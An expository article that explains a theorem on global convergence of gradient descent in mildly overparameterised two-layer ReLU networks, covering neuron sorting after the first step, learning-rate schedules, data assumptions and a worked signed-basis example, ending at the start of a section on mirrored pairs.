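# Global convergence of gradient descent at a polynomial rate in overparameterised two-layer neural networks

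## The training problem and the convergence theorem

A global convergence theorem for a neural network proves that training from random weights brings the network's error on its training examples down to zero. The training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Networks routinely fit their training data in practice, but proofs that they must do so are scarcer, and many assume an extremely wide network or begin when training has already almost succeeded. Wang and Ma (2022), in *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks*, avoid both assumptions for a network with one hidden layer. Their Theorem 5.2 covers training from the first step onwards and guarantees that the error falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of steps. The theorem requires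 a restrictive condition on the data and an unusual schedule of step sizes.

### The network and its training

A two-layer ReLU network turns an input vector x with d coordinates into one number:

f(x) = Σ_k a_k max(0, b_k · x), with k running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron with a vector of input weights b_k and a single output weight a_k. The number of neurons, m, is the width of the network. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is active on x when b_k · x is positive, and otherwise it adds nothing to the output. The two layers have m(d + 1) weights in total, which form a single vector θ. The network is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples.

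The task is to separate two classes. There are n training examples, each an input x_i of length at most 1 with a label y_i equal to +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x_i) is the network's guess at the label. The product y_i f(x_i), called the margin, is positive exactly when the guess is right. A loss function ℓ converts each margin into a penalty, and the training loss is the average penalty:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i f(x_i)).

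Common choices are the exponential loss, ℓ(z) = e^(−z), and the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Gradient descent then applies the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η_t ∇L(θ(t)),

where ∇L is the vector of slopes of the loss in each weight and η_t is the learning rate, or step size, at step t. For a single neuron the rule amounts to two updates:

- a_k increases by (η_t/n) Σ_i |ℓ′(y_i f(x_i))| y_i max(0, b_k · x_i);
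- b_k increases by (η_t/n) Σ_i |ℓ′(y_i f(x_i))| y_i a_k x_i, where the sum runs only over examples on which the neuron is active.

Much of the later argument depends on details of these two lines. An example moves only the neurons active on it, so a neuron that is inactive on every example stays fixed from then on. The change in b_k is proportional to a_k, and its direction depends on whether the sign of a_k agrees with the label. Two neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates and remain identical, which is one reason to start from random weights.

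### Exponential and polynomial rates

A loss falls at an exponential rate when each step removes at least a fixed fraction of what is left. Papers on optimisation call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the loss falls along a straight line. A loss falls at a polynomial rate when its value after t steps is of order t^(−r) for some positive r. The table shows how many steps some simple loss curves take to reach two levels of loss.

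| Loss after t steps | Steps to reach 0.01 | Steps to reach 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t (exponential) | 44 | 88 |
| 0.99^t (exponential) | 459 | 917 |
| 1/t² (polynomial, r = 2) | 10 | 100 |
| 1/t (polynomial, r = 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/√t (polynomial, r = 1/2) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Squaring the target error, from 0.01 to 0.0001, doubles the number of steps needed at an exponential rate and squares it at a polynomial rate. An exponential curve always falls below a polynomial one eventually, but this can take many steps. For example, 0.99^t drops below 1/t² only after about 1,450 steps, when both are near 5 × 10⁻⁷. At a polynomial rate, the number of steps needed depends mostly on the exponent r.

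The convergence rate also depends on the learning rate. For example, in a model with a single weight w and loss L = e^(−w), the gradient has the same magnitude as the loss. With a small constant learning rate η, w therefore grows like log(1 + ηt) and the loss falls like 1/(1 + ηt), a polynomial rate with r = 1. With the learning rate c/L, which grows as the loss shrinks, w increases by exactly c at every step and the loss shrinks by the factor e^(−c), an exponential rate. Wang and Ma's learning rate schedule also depends on the loss, with a correction needed because both layers of the network are trained.

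### Why convergence is not obvious

When a loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Gradient descent with suitable steps therefore cannot settle at a worse point. The training loss of a two-layer network is not convex, and two training examples are enough to show this. The inputs are x = 1, with label +1, and x = −1, with label −1. A network of two neurons with a = (1, −1) and b = (1, −1) has output f(x) = x, so both margins are 1 and the logistic loss is 0.313. Exchanging the two neurons gives a = (−1, 1) and b = (−1, 1), with the same function and the same loss. Halfway between these two settings, all the weights are zero, so the output is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whereas a convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

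At the halfway point, all the weights are zero. The gradient is also zero, since the slope of f in a_k is max(0, b_k · x) and its slope in b_k is a multiple of a_k, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. The point is a saddle, because some small moves away from it lower the loss (towards either of the two networks above) and others raise it. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that when gradient descent starts near this saddle, the loss barely changes until the weights have turned towards a direction of escape, and then drops suddenly. With two layers, the size of the weights grows like e^(2st) along such a direction, where s is its escape speed, so making the initial weights ten times smaller delays the escape by a fixed time, log(10)/(2s).

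Wang and Ma likewise write that their network starts close to the saddle at zero. This is true of its input weights and outputs, but not of the whole weight vector, because the m output weights start at ±1/√m and their squares sum to 1. The weight vector therefore starts at a distance of at least 1 from zero, however small the input weights are. This helps the proof a good deal, because the update of b_k is proportional to a_k and so has a useful size from the first step.

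Saddles slow training, and a local minimum that is not global can stop it. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an explicit example with a single ReLU, where gradient descent settles at such a minimum and never fits one of the training examples. Networks with more neurons can also get stuck. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied networks trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same form, and simulated training from 10,000 random starts. With 17 neurons in each network, many runs ended at one of several distinct positive levels of loss. Some neurons pointed against the teacher's neurons and the rest had shifted to compensate, which held them all in place. Adding two neurons to the trained network removed most of these traps, and the final losses clustered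 near zero.

Researchers are only now settling the smallest cases. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proves that for a network of two neurons with fixed output weights, and two teacher neurons at most a right angle apart, every point of zero gradient where both neurons have nonzero weights is a global minimum or a saddle. Training both layers at once adds further saddles, and *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that a two-neuron network trained this way still converges when the target is a linear function. All of these results concern squared error, so they do not show that a classifier with logistic loss will get stuck, but they do show that no general property of two-layer ReLU networks prevents this, and that a convergence proof has to use something about the data, the starting point or the width.

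Logistic and exponential losses pose a separate difficulty because they are positive at every finite margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) states that, as a result, when a linear classifier can separate the data, the loss has no finite minimiser and weights that drive it to zero must diverge to infinity. In the two-layer network, inputs have length at most 1, so |f(x)| is at most Σ_k |a_k| ‖b_k‖, which is at most half of ‖θ‖². A logistic loss of 0.01 therefore requires a margin of at least 4.60 on some example, and hence ‖θ‖² of at least 9.2. For a loss of 0.0001, these bounds rise to 9.21 and 18.4. Since the weights have no finite limit, a proof cannot track their distance from one. Their growth is also a risk, because larger weights make the loss more sharply curved relative to its value.

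Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed the late phase of this process for a broad class of networks. They showed that once the loss falls below a threshold low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, it tends to zero while the weights grow without limit. Their theorem assumes that the loss reaches this threshold, but when training starts from random weights, saddles and bad minima could interfere before it does.

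### Theorem 5.2 of Wang and Ma

The theorem applies to exponential-type losses. In Wang and Ma's definition ℓ is a positive, non-increasing and twice continuously differentiable function of the margin z, and there are constants g_a, g_b and h such that

- −ℓ′(z) ≤ g_b ℓ(z) and 0 ≤ ℓ″(z) ≤ h ℓ(z) for every z;
- −ℓ′(z) ≥ g_a ℓ(z) for z ≥ 0, with g_a positive.

The definition requires the slope and curvature to be at most fixed multiples of the loss and, on correctly classified examples, the slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the loss. For the exponential loss, all three constants equal 1. For the logistic loss, g_a = 1/2 and g_b = h = 1 suffice. The lower bound stops at z = 0 because the logistic loss of a badly misclassified example keeps growing while its slope never exceeds 1. The definition excludes squared error and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) because both reach zero at a finite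 margin.

Each output weight a_k starts at +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. Each input weight vector b_k starts as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance κ²/(md) in every coordinate, so its typical length is κ/√m. The theorem requires the initialisation scale κ to be at most of order η₀μ₀/n, where η₀ is the learning rate of the first step and μ₀ is a positive constant from the data assumption. That assumption is roughly that inputs of the same class never point away from each other and inputs of different classes never point towards each other. The width m must be at least of order log(n/δ), where δ is the chosen failure probability.

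Gradient descent on both layers, with the learning rates in the middle column, then satisfies the bounds on the right:

| Steps | Learning rate | Bound on the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | η₀ ≤ 1/(2√2) | none |
| 1 ≤ t < T₀ | η_t = c / (t L(θ(t))) | L(θ(t)) ≤ L(θ(1)) / t^(Vc/2) |
| t ≥ T₀ | η_t = c′ / L(θ(t))^(1 − 1/(2r)) | L(θ(t)) = O(1/t^r) |

All of this holds with probability at least 1 − δ − 2me^(−2d) over the random initial weights.

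The constant c can be any positive number up to 1/(6(1 + 2η₀)² + 2). This limit is about 0.051 at the largest permitted η₀ and approaches 0.125 as η₀ shrinks to zero. V is a positive constant, calculated from the data, the width and δ, that measures how large the gradient must be relative to the loss. The exponent of the middle phase, Vc/2, is below 1/500 for every data set. The schedule changes at step T₀, which is (n log 2)^(2/(Vc)) rounded up. By then the bound of the middle phase has fallen to order 1/n, the level at which Lyu and Li's analysis applies. The log 2 is the logistic loss at margin zero, and ℓ(0) replaces it for other exponential-type losses.

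In the last phase the user can choose any r ≥ 1, which is what Wang and Ma mean by an arbitrary polynomial rate. The learning rate is c′/√L for r = 1 and approaches c′/L as r increases. The theorem requires c′ to be "sufficiently small" but gives no value for it. It also doesn't give the constant inside O(1/t^r), which may depend on r and on everything else in the problem. The middle phase is therefore the only one with a bound that a reader can evaluate.

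The term 2me^(−2d) in the probability is too small. It is meant to cover the chance that some initial vector b_k is more than twice its typical length. For d = 16 the exact chance is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per neuron, while 2e^(−2d) is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A standard tail bound for Gaussian vectors gives me^(−0.8d) instead. The error is harmless in practice, because the true chance is under one in 10,000 even with 400 neurons in 16 dimensions, and nothing else in the theorem changes.

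The width condition distinguishes the theorem from proofs that depend on very wide networks. The required width is of order log(n/δ), so a thousand times as many examples add only a fixed number of neurons. Some dependence on δ is to be expected, because the output weights all start positive with probability 2^(−m), and the network then cannot produce a negative output until one of them changes sign. The theorem covers overparameterised networks, but its width condition does not require more weights than examples, which is why Wang and Ma chose the phrase "mildly parameterized".

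### The signed-basis data

A small data set makes it possible to test the theorem's conditions and constants by hand. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The signed-basis data consist of e_1, …, e_d with label +1 and −e_1, …, −e_d with label −1, so n = 2d. When d = 16, there are 32 examples and a network with m neurons has 17m weights, so any network with two or more neurons is overparameterised on these data.

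The 32 training examples repeat the two-point example above along each of 16 axes. Coordinate j of the input weights affects only the outputs on e_j and −e_j, which keeps the calculations short. Every neuron starts out active on exactly one member of each pair, and hence on 16 examples. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, call data symmetric when every input x comes with its opposite −x. If the data are also separable, the two must have opposite labels. For such data they proved that training by infinitely small steps from small initial weights leads to the linear classifier with the largest margin. Their network uses a leaky ReLU, which lets negative inputs through at a reduced slope, so the result does not transfer directly to the plain ReLU.

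Two neurons are enough to fit the signed-basis data. If their output weights are s and −s, and all their input weights are s and −s respectively, the network computes f(x) = s²(x_1 + … + x_16) and has a margin of s² on every example. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−s²)), which falls to 0.01 at s = 2.14 and 0.0001 at s = 3.03. Because such weights exist, training on these data tests whether gradient descent finds them from a random start, and how well the constants V and c account for its actual speed.

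Wang and Ma's proof begins with the first gradient step, which sorts the neurons so that each one is active on exactly the examples whose label has the same sign as its output weight. They use this sorting to derive the gradient lower bound ‖∇L‖² ≥ V L², which holds at every later step, so the path contains no stationary point with positive loss. They then show that the weights grow no faster than order √t under the learning rate c/(tL). This keeps the curvature low enough for every step to reduce the loss and gives the rate t^(−Vc/2). Once the loss is of order 1/n, they apply the theorem of Lyu and Li, whose bound becomes 1/t^r with the larger learning rate of the last phase.

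## How the first gradient step sorts the neurons

A neuron raises the margin of example i only if its output weight a_k has the same sign as the label y_i and the neuron is active on x_i. Wang and Ma divide the neurons into four groups according to these two properties, with a separate division for each example:

| Group for example i | Sign of a_k | Active on x_i? | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
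| True-living | same as y_i | yes | raises it |
| True-dead | same as y_i | no | none |
| False-living | opposite to y_i | yes | lowers it |
| False-dead | opposite to y_i | no | none |

They call this division the neuron partition. A neuron can belong to different groups for different examples. For instance, a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on inputs of both classes is true-living for the positive inputs and false-living for the negative ones. At initialisation, a_k is equally likely to be positive or negative, and neuron k is independently equally likely to be active or inactive on x_i, so each group holds a quarter of the neurons on average.

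Lemma C.5 states that the first gradient step empties two of the groups for all n examples at once. Every true-dead neuron becomes true-living, and every false-living neuron becomes false-dead.

### The direction of the first update

Applied to the first step, the update rule for the input weights gives

b_k(1) = b_k(0) + (η₀/n) a_k(0) Σ_j q_j y_j x_j,

where the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active at the start, and q_j = |ℓ′(y_j f(x_j))| is the steepness of the loss at example j. (The appendix of Wang and Ma prints the general update without the label y_j, but their later calculations include it.)

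Whether the neuron is active on x_i after the step depends on the sign of b_k(1) · x_i. Taking the inner product of the update with x_i, and inserting y_i² = 1, gives

b_k(1) · x_i = b_k(0) · x_i + (η₀/n) y_i a_k(0) Σ_j q_j (y_i x_i) · (y_j x_j).

The data assumption settles the sign of every term in this sum. Two inputs of the same class have an inner product of at least zero, and their labels multiply to +1. Two inputs of different classes have an inner product of at most zero, and their labels multiply to −1. In both cases (y_i x_i) · (y_j x_j) is at least zero. The change in b_k · x_i therefore has the sign of y_i a_k(0), or is zero, whichever examples the neuron happens to be active on. Each group then behaves as follows:

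- For a true-living neuron, b_k · x_i starts positive and rises, so the neuron stays active on x_i.
- For a false-dead neuron, b_k · x_i starts at or below zero and cannot rise, so the neuron stays inactive.
- For a true-dead neuron, b_k · x_i starts at or below zero and rises. The neuron becomes active if the rise exceeds the initial shortfall.
- For a false-living neuron, b_k · x_i starts positive and falls. The neuron becomes inactive if the fall is at least as large as the initial value.

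The names "true" and "false" still apply at the next step only if a_k keeps its sign. The first step can increase or decrease a_k, because the neuron may still be active on examples of both classes. But the change is proportional to the input weights, which start very small. Lemma C.4 shows that each output weight keeps at least a fraction 1 − 2η₀²/n of its initial size, so none changes sign.

### How small the initial weights must be

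The two groups of neurons that stay on the same side of zero do so at any initial scale. The scale κ and the data constant μ₀ matter for the neurons that have to cross zero.

A true-dead neuron is inactive on x_i, so x_i itself contributes nothing to its update, and some other example has to supply the push. The constant μ₀ guarantees that one does. Whenever a neuron is inactive on x_i, it must be active on at least one other example x_j with (y_i x_i) · (y_j x_j) ≥ μ₀. The rise in b_k · x_i is then at least η₀ q_j μ₀/(n√m). With high probability every initial vector b_k has length at most 2κ/√m, so the initial shortfall is no larger than that. The factor √m cancels, and the neuron is certain to become active if

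κ < η₀ q μ₀ / (2n),

where q is the smallest of the q_j. The initial outputs are at most 2κ in size, which keeps every margin close to zero and every q_j close to |ℓ′(0)|. For the logistic loss this is 1/2, and the condition becomes roughly κ < η₀μ₀/(4n). The theorem's requirement that κ be at most of order η₀μ₀/n comes from this comparison.

A false-living neuron is active on x_i, and the contribution from x_i alone is enough to make b_k · x_i negative when κ is small. The initial value of b_k · x_i is at most 2κ‖x_i‖/√m, and it falls by at least η₀ q_i ‖x_i‖²/(n√m), so κ < η₀ q ‖x_i‖/(2n) is sufficient. Wang and Ma take ‖x_i‖ = 1 here, although their assumptions also allow shorter inputs. The μ₀ condition easily closes this gap. Applying it to −x_i shows that some x_j of length at most 1 has an inner product with x_i of size at least μ₀. Hence ‖x_i‖ is at least μ₀, and the bound on κ from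 the true-dead case also covers this one.

The same inequality gives a lower limit on the first learning rate, η₀ > 2nκ/(qμ₀). The first step has to be long enough to outweigh everything in b_k(0), which is possible because the output weights start about 1/κ times as large as the input weights.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) assumes that all inputs are orthogonal to one another, so (y_i x_i) · (y_j x_j) is zero for any two different examples and nothing supplies this push. Once b_k · x_i is negative, it never changes again. A true-dead neuron therefore stays true-dead throughout training, and only neurons that were active on an example from the start can fit it.

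### The first step on the signed-basis data

In the signed-basis data, we can follow each coordinate of b_k separately. Suppose a neuron has a positive output weight. If coordinate j of b_k is positive, the neuron is active on e_j, which has label +1, and the update adds a positive multiple of e_j. If the coordinate is negative, the neuron is active on −e_j, which has label −1. The two minus signs cancel, so the update again adds a positive multiple of e_j. Every coordinate therefore increases by η₀ q/(n√m), or decreases by that amount if the neuron's output weight is negative.

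With the logistic loss, η₀ = 0.35 and n = 32, the amount is 0.35/(64√m), or about 0.0055/√m. The table follows three coordinates of one starting vector, in units of 1/√m. Their sizes are plausible for κ = 0.002.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.0004 | −0.0007 | 0.0010 |
| After the step, if a_k is positive | 0.0059 | 0.0048 | 0.0065 |
| After the step, if a_k is negative | −0.0051 | −0.0062 | −0.0045 |

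A neuron with all coordinates positive is active on e_1, …, e_16 and inactive on their negatives, while a neuron with all coordinates negative is active only on the negatives. Here μ₀ is 1, ignoring coordinates that are exactly zero, which do not occur in a random draw. The sorting is certain when 2κ is below 0.0055, or κ below about 0.0027.

This limit is cautious because it allows for the whole length of b_k(0) lying along one coordinate, whereas a typical coordinate has size κ/(4√m). With 100 neurons there are 1,600 coordinates, and the chance that at least one fails to cross stays below 1% for κ up to about 0.005. At κ = 1, the first step would correct fewer than 2% of the coordinates with the wrong sign. Later steps would keep pushing the rest in the right direction as long as the output weights kept their signs, so sorting would take many steps instead of one.

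If half the output weights are positive, every margin after the first step is about 0.0027. The network now classifies all 32 examples correctly, but the training loss has fallen only from 0.6931 to 0.6918. Almost all of the reduction in loss happens after this step, when the neurons are already sorted.

### Why the sorting is permanent

After the first step, each neuron is active on exactly the examples whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. Lemma C.6 proves by induction that this remains true at every later step. Suppose it holds at some step t ≥ 1.

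The output weight a_k changes by (η_t/n) Σ_i q_i y_i (b_k · x_i), summed over the examples on which the neuron is active. The labels of these examples all have the sign of a_k, so every term does too, and |a_k| grows. The change in b_k · x_i has the same formula as in the first step, with t in place of 0, and again has the sign of y_i a_k. Since b_k · x_i is positive and rises on examples where the neuron is active, and is negative and cannot rise on the others, the same statement holds at step t + 1.

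The learning rate enters this argument only as a positive factor. A step of any length moves b_k · x_i further from zero or leaves it unchanged, so even a very large step cannot switch a neuron on or off. Wang and Ma therefore don't need to limit how far the weights move, as most arguments of this kind do. For example, *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives a general condition under which a ReLU network's activation pattern stays the same. Every b_k · x_i must start at least some distance ρ from zero and then change by less than ρ, so using the condition requires first bounding how far the weights move.

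The argument also depends on the choice of loss. An exponential-type loss always has a negative slope on correctly classified examples, so a larger margin always lowers it. Wang and Ma also use the neuron partition for squared error, but only over an early period in which all outputs stay between −1 and 1. Once an output passes its target of ±1, the slope of the squared error changes sign, the example's contribution to the gradient reverses direction, and the induction fails.

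Correct classification, which is Lemma C.7, follows directly. From step 1 on, no false-living neurons remain, so the margin of example i is

y_i f(x_i) = Σ_k |a_k| (b_k · x_i), over the neurons whose output weight has the sign of y_i.

Every term is positive, so the sum is positive as long as at least one neuron has the right sign. This fails only if all the output weights start with the same sign, which is unlikely. Both factors in each term grow or stay the same at every step, so no margin ever shrinks and the training loss never rises, whatever the learning rate. Wang and Ma need their particular learning rates to prove how fast the loss falls.

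Lemma C.6 also shows that, in every step after the first, the sign of b · x_i stays the same at every point b on the line segment from b_k(t) to b_k(t+1). ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the training loss has kinks where some b_k · x_i is zero. Steps after the first don't cross these kinks, so the loss is smooth along each one, and the rest of the proof can use its curvature to estimate how much the step lowers the loss.

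### Two linear networks

Let K₊ be the set of neurons with positive output weights and K₋ the set with negative ones. On a positive example all the neurons in K₊ are active and all those in K₋ are silent, so max(0, b_k · x_i) is simply b_k · x_i for the first set and zero for the second:

- f(x_i) = Σ_k a_k (b_k · x_i) over K₊, if y_i = +1;
- f(x_i) = Σ_k a_k (b_k · x_i) over K₋, if y_i = −1.

Each formula describes a two-layer linear network with no ReLU, whose output is a weighted sum of the neurons' inner products with the input. The two networks share no weights or training examples, so the training loss splits into a sum L₊ + L₋, where L₊ depends only on K₊ and L₋ only on K₋. Gradient descent on the whole network therefore trains the two parts separately, linked only by the learning rate, which in the theorem depends on the total loss.

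On the signed-basis data, one linear network trains on e_1, …, e_16 with label +1 and the other on their negatives with label −1. Each network still has the saddle at zero, but its output weights barely shrink in the first step and then only grow, so training moves away from it. The reduction to two linear networks applies only to the training inputs. On a new input such as (e_1 − e_2)/√2, neurons from both sets can be active, and the network as a whole is still nonlinear.

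Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, had already proved that the network splits in this way under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their setting both layers start close to zero, and inputs of the same class must have strictly positive inner products, which excludes the signed-basis data. They show that after some time T, which they do not estimate, each neuron is either active on only one class or no longer changes. They then apply known results for linear networks to each part and find that its neurons all turn towards the direction that gives the largest margin on that class.

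They also tested the prediction with finite steps, training a network of 100 neurons on 500 examples in 20 dimensions using stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate. The input weight matrix ended with an effective rank of two, as expected if the neurons form two groups that each share one direction. The split therefore does not seem to depend on infinitely small steps or an unusual learning rate schedule.

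The idea of a ReLU network as a set of linear networks with switches predates both proofs. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) write each ReLU as the product of its input and a gate, which is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each training example then has its own active sub-network, consisting of the neurons whose gates are open. Lakshminarayanan and Singh distinguish learning that changes the weights inside fixed sub-networks from learning that changes the sub-networks themselves. Wang and Ma acknowledge the similarity to their neuron partition. In these terms, their Lemmas C.5 and C.6 mean that all the changes of sub-network happen in the first step.

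Networks in practice behave differently. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) found that the gates of ReLU networks keep changing throughout training on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they froze the gates and trained only the remaining weights, networks with gates taken from late in training did as well on new images as a standard network, while those with gates from early in training did clearly worse. The theorem therefore describes a problem in which the gates need very little training.

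### When sorting is slower or does not last

The sorting is fast because the weights in the two layers start at different sizes. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, studied gradient flow on similar data with |a_k| = ‖b_k‖ at the start and both very small. A small output weight makes the gradient on b_k small, so the neurons turn gradually. They proved that sorting finishes within a time of order (log n)/√μ, where μ is the smallest cosine between any two of the vectors y_i x_i and must be positive. This supplies the estimate missing from Phuong and Lampert, but it requires far smaller initial weights. The permitted scale is of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n), divided by the square root of the width. For 32 examples the exponential factor is about 10⁻⁴⁸ even when μ = 1, compared with a limit of 0.0027 for κ in the signed-basis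 calculation.

In their setting, some neurons never join either group. A neuron with a positive output weight that is initially active only on negative examples rotates away from them. It may become inactive on every example before it becomes active on a positive one, and it then receives no further updates. Min and colleagues show that this cannot happen to a neuron that is initially active on at least one example of its own class. It cannot happen to any neuron in Wang and Ma's theorem, because the μ₀ condition rules out neurons that are inactive on every example.

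The activation pattern can also stabilise without exact signs. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* covers squared error with inputs drawn at random in a very high dimension. Inner products between different inputs can have either sign, but they are small compared with the inputs' squared lengths, so each example's effect on itself outweighs the combined effect of the others. With high probability, the pattern settles quickly for arbitrary labels. This requires an effective dimension of at least order n², whereas the signed-basis data have dimension d = n/2.

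Sorting by class can also happen when the inner products have the wrong signs, as a small example in *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows. They trained a ReLU network of 128 neurons with squared error on four inputs, with positive examples (1, 1, Δ) and (−1, −1, Δ) and negative examples (1, −1, −Δ) and (−1, 1, −Δ). They compared it with two gated linear networks, one with a pathway for each class and the other with a pathway for each example. The ReLU network followed whichever of the two learned faster, which was the one with a pathway for each class when Δ was above √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the one with a pathway for each example when Δ was below that.

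The two positive inputs have inner product Δ² − 2, so Wang and Ma's assumption requires Δ to be at least √2 (about 1.41). In the simulations, the neurons still sort by class when Δ is between 0.82 and 1.41, but the sign argument does not explain why. They do not sort by class when Δ is below 0.82, although a linear classifier can separate the classes for any Δ above zero.

When the two classes lie close together, neurons can switch on and off long after training begins. Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, analysed gradient flow on data with two distinct inputs, x₊ and x₋, separated by a small angle, with more copies of x₊ than of x₋. In their numerical example, the angle is 12 degrees and there are four copies of x₊ for each copy of x₋. To sort a neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on both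 inputs, training would have to decrease b_k · x₋. At the start, each copy of x₋ pushes this value down with strength 1, but the four corresponding copies of x₊ together push it up with strength 4 cos 12°, or about 3.9. The neuron therefore stays active on x₋, which makes it false-living for that input.

The network misclassifies x₋ for a long time, with accuracy at 80%. After this period, the neurons with positive output weights switch off on x₋, as they would have in the first step on well-separated data. Later still, all the surviving neurons with negative output weights switch back on for x₊, returning from false-dead to false-living. Lemma C.6 rules out this change when the inner products have the right signs.

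## The conditions on data, initial weights and width

The sorting argument works only if every pair of training examples has an inner product of the right sign, and if every neuron is active on some example that can move it in the right direction. Wang and Ma state both requirements in their Assumption 4.1. The theorem also requires the random initial input weights to be short enough for the first step to outweigh them, and the output weights to include both positive and negative values.

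### Inner products within and between classes

Part (i) of the assumption requires half of the n examples to have label +1 and half to have label −1. It also requires z_i · z_j ≥ 0 for every i and j, where z_i = y_i x_i is the input multiplied by its label. This second condition, which the sorting argument used, means that negating the inputs with label −1 puts all the input vectors within 90 degrees of one another. The equal class sizes only simplify the formulas, because the sorting argument never uses the number of examples in a class.

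A linear classifier can always separate such data. Let w be the sum of all the z_j. Then w · z_i equals ‖x_i‖² plus nonnegative terms, so the sign of w · x is the correct label for every training example. For the signed-basis data, w = (2, …, 2). Adding the z_j therefore gives a classifier for any data set the theorem covers. The theorem is interesting because it shows that gradient descent on a non-convex loss also finds one.

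The condition is hard to satisfy because it applies to all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose 10 inputs point in random directions in a high-dimensional space. Each of the 45 pairs then has the right sign with probability 1/2, almost independently of the others, so the set satisfies part (i) with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Wang and Ma suggest a way to make images satisfy part (i). Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have an inner product of at least zero. Replacing x with −x for every image in the second class then gives all pairs the right sign. However, this leaves the first class with only non-negative pixels and the second with only non-positive ones, so an image's class can be read from the sign of its pixel sum. A network trained on these images learns to tell positive images from negative ones, and preparing a new image for it requires already knowing the image's class.

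Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) assume a stricter version of part (i) in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data*. They require the cosine between two inputs to be at least some positive μ_s within a class and at most some negative −μ_d between classes, which excludes the signed-basis data. They call the assumption strong but accept it because a single hidden layer has limited power to merge the examples of a class, and because precise results about where the weights end up exist only for data with a simple structure. They report that simple real data satisfy the condition approximately, and that networks trained on these data behave as their theorem predicts.

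### An active example for every neuron

Part (ii) concerns the neurons that start out inactive on an example. It requires a constant μ₀ > 0 such that

min over i and v with v · x_i ≤ 0 of [ max over j with v · x_j > 0 of z_i · z_j ] ≥ μ₀.

Here v stands for a neuron's initial input weights, and z_i · z_j measures how strongly an active example x_j pushes b · x_i in the right direction. With inputs of length at most 1, μ₀ cannot exceed 1.

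As written, the minimum includes v = 0, for which no example is active, so the condition fails on any data. If we exclude only this vector, part (ii) still requires every direction v to have a positive inner product with at least one input, because otherwise the inner maximum would be over an empty set. The origin must then lie strictly inside the convex hull of the inputs, which is the smallest convex region containing them. This requires at least d + 1 points in d dimensions, so n must exceed d. This version of the condition also fails if one pixel is blank in every image, since a neuron whose only nonzero weight is on that pixel is never active.

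The signed-basis data surround the origin but do not satisfy the condition as written. The vector v = e_1 is inactive on e_2 because their inner product is zero. It is active only on e_1, which is orthogonal to e_2 and so exerts no push. The same problem arises for some other vectors v with a zero coordinate. When every coordinate of v is nonzero, if v is inactive on an input, it is active on that input's negative, and the push has strength 1.

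The proof applies part (ii) only to the m initial weight vectors, which are Gaussian and so have a zero coordinate with probability zero. The condition therefore only needs to hold for almost every v (all v outside a set of measure zero). The signed-basis data satisfy this weaker condition with μ₀ = 1, and it no longer requires n > d. For example, the two inputs e_1 and −e_1, with opposite labels, satisfy it even in 100 dimensions.

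Part (ii) can be checked with a finite test instead of a search over all v. For each i, let S_i contain x_i and every x_j with z_i · z_j ≥ μ₀. Part (ii) holds for almost every v exactly when, for each i, some weighted average of the inputs in S_i is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If no such average is zero for some i, a standard separation theorem gives a direction v whose inner product with every input in S_i is negative. A neuron near that direction is inactive on x_i and on every example that could push it strongly enough. Conversely, if such an average is zero, the same weighted average of the inner products of v with these inputs is zero, so they cannot all be negative.

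The table shows the result for five small sets of unit-length inputs.

| Inputs labelled +1 | Inputs labelled −1 | Largest μ₀ for almost every v | Neurons that violate part (ii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_1, …, e_d | −e_1, …, −e_d | 1 | none |
| e_1, …, e_(n/2) | e_(n/2+1), …, e_n | none | all that are inactive on some example |
| e_1, e_2 | −e_1, −e_3 | none | all that are inactive on e_2 or −e_3 |
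| at 0° and 60° on a circle | at 200° and 220° | 0.5 | none |
| at 0° on a circle | at 190° | none | 1 in 36 |

The second row covers orthonormal data without mirror images. About half of the neurons start out inactive on a given example and stay inactive on it, as on any orthogonal data.

### Mirrored pairs

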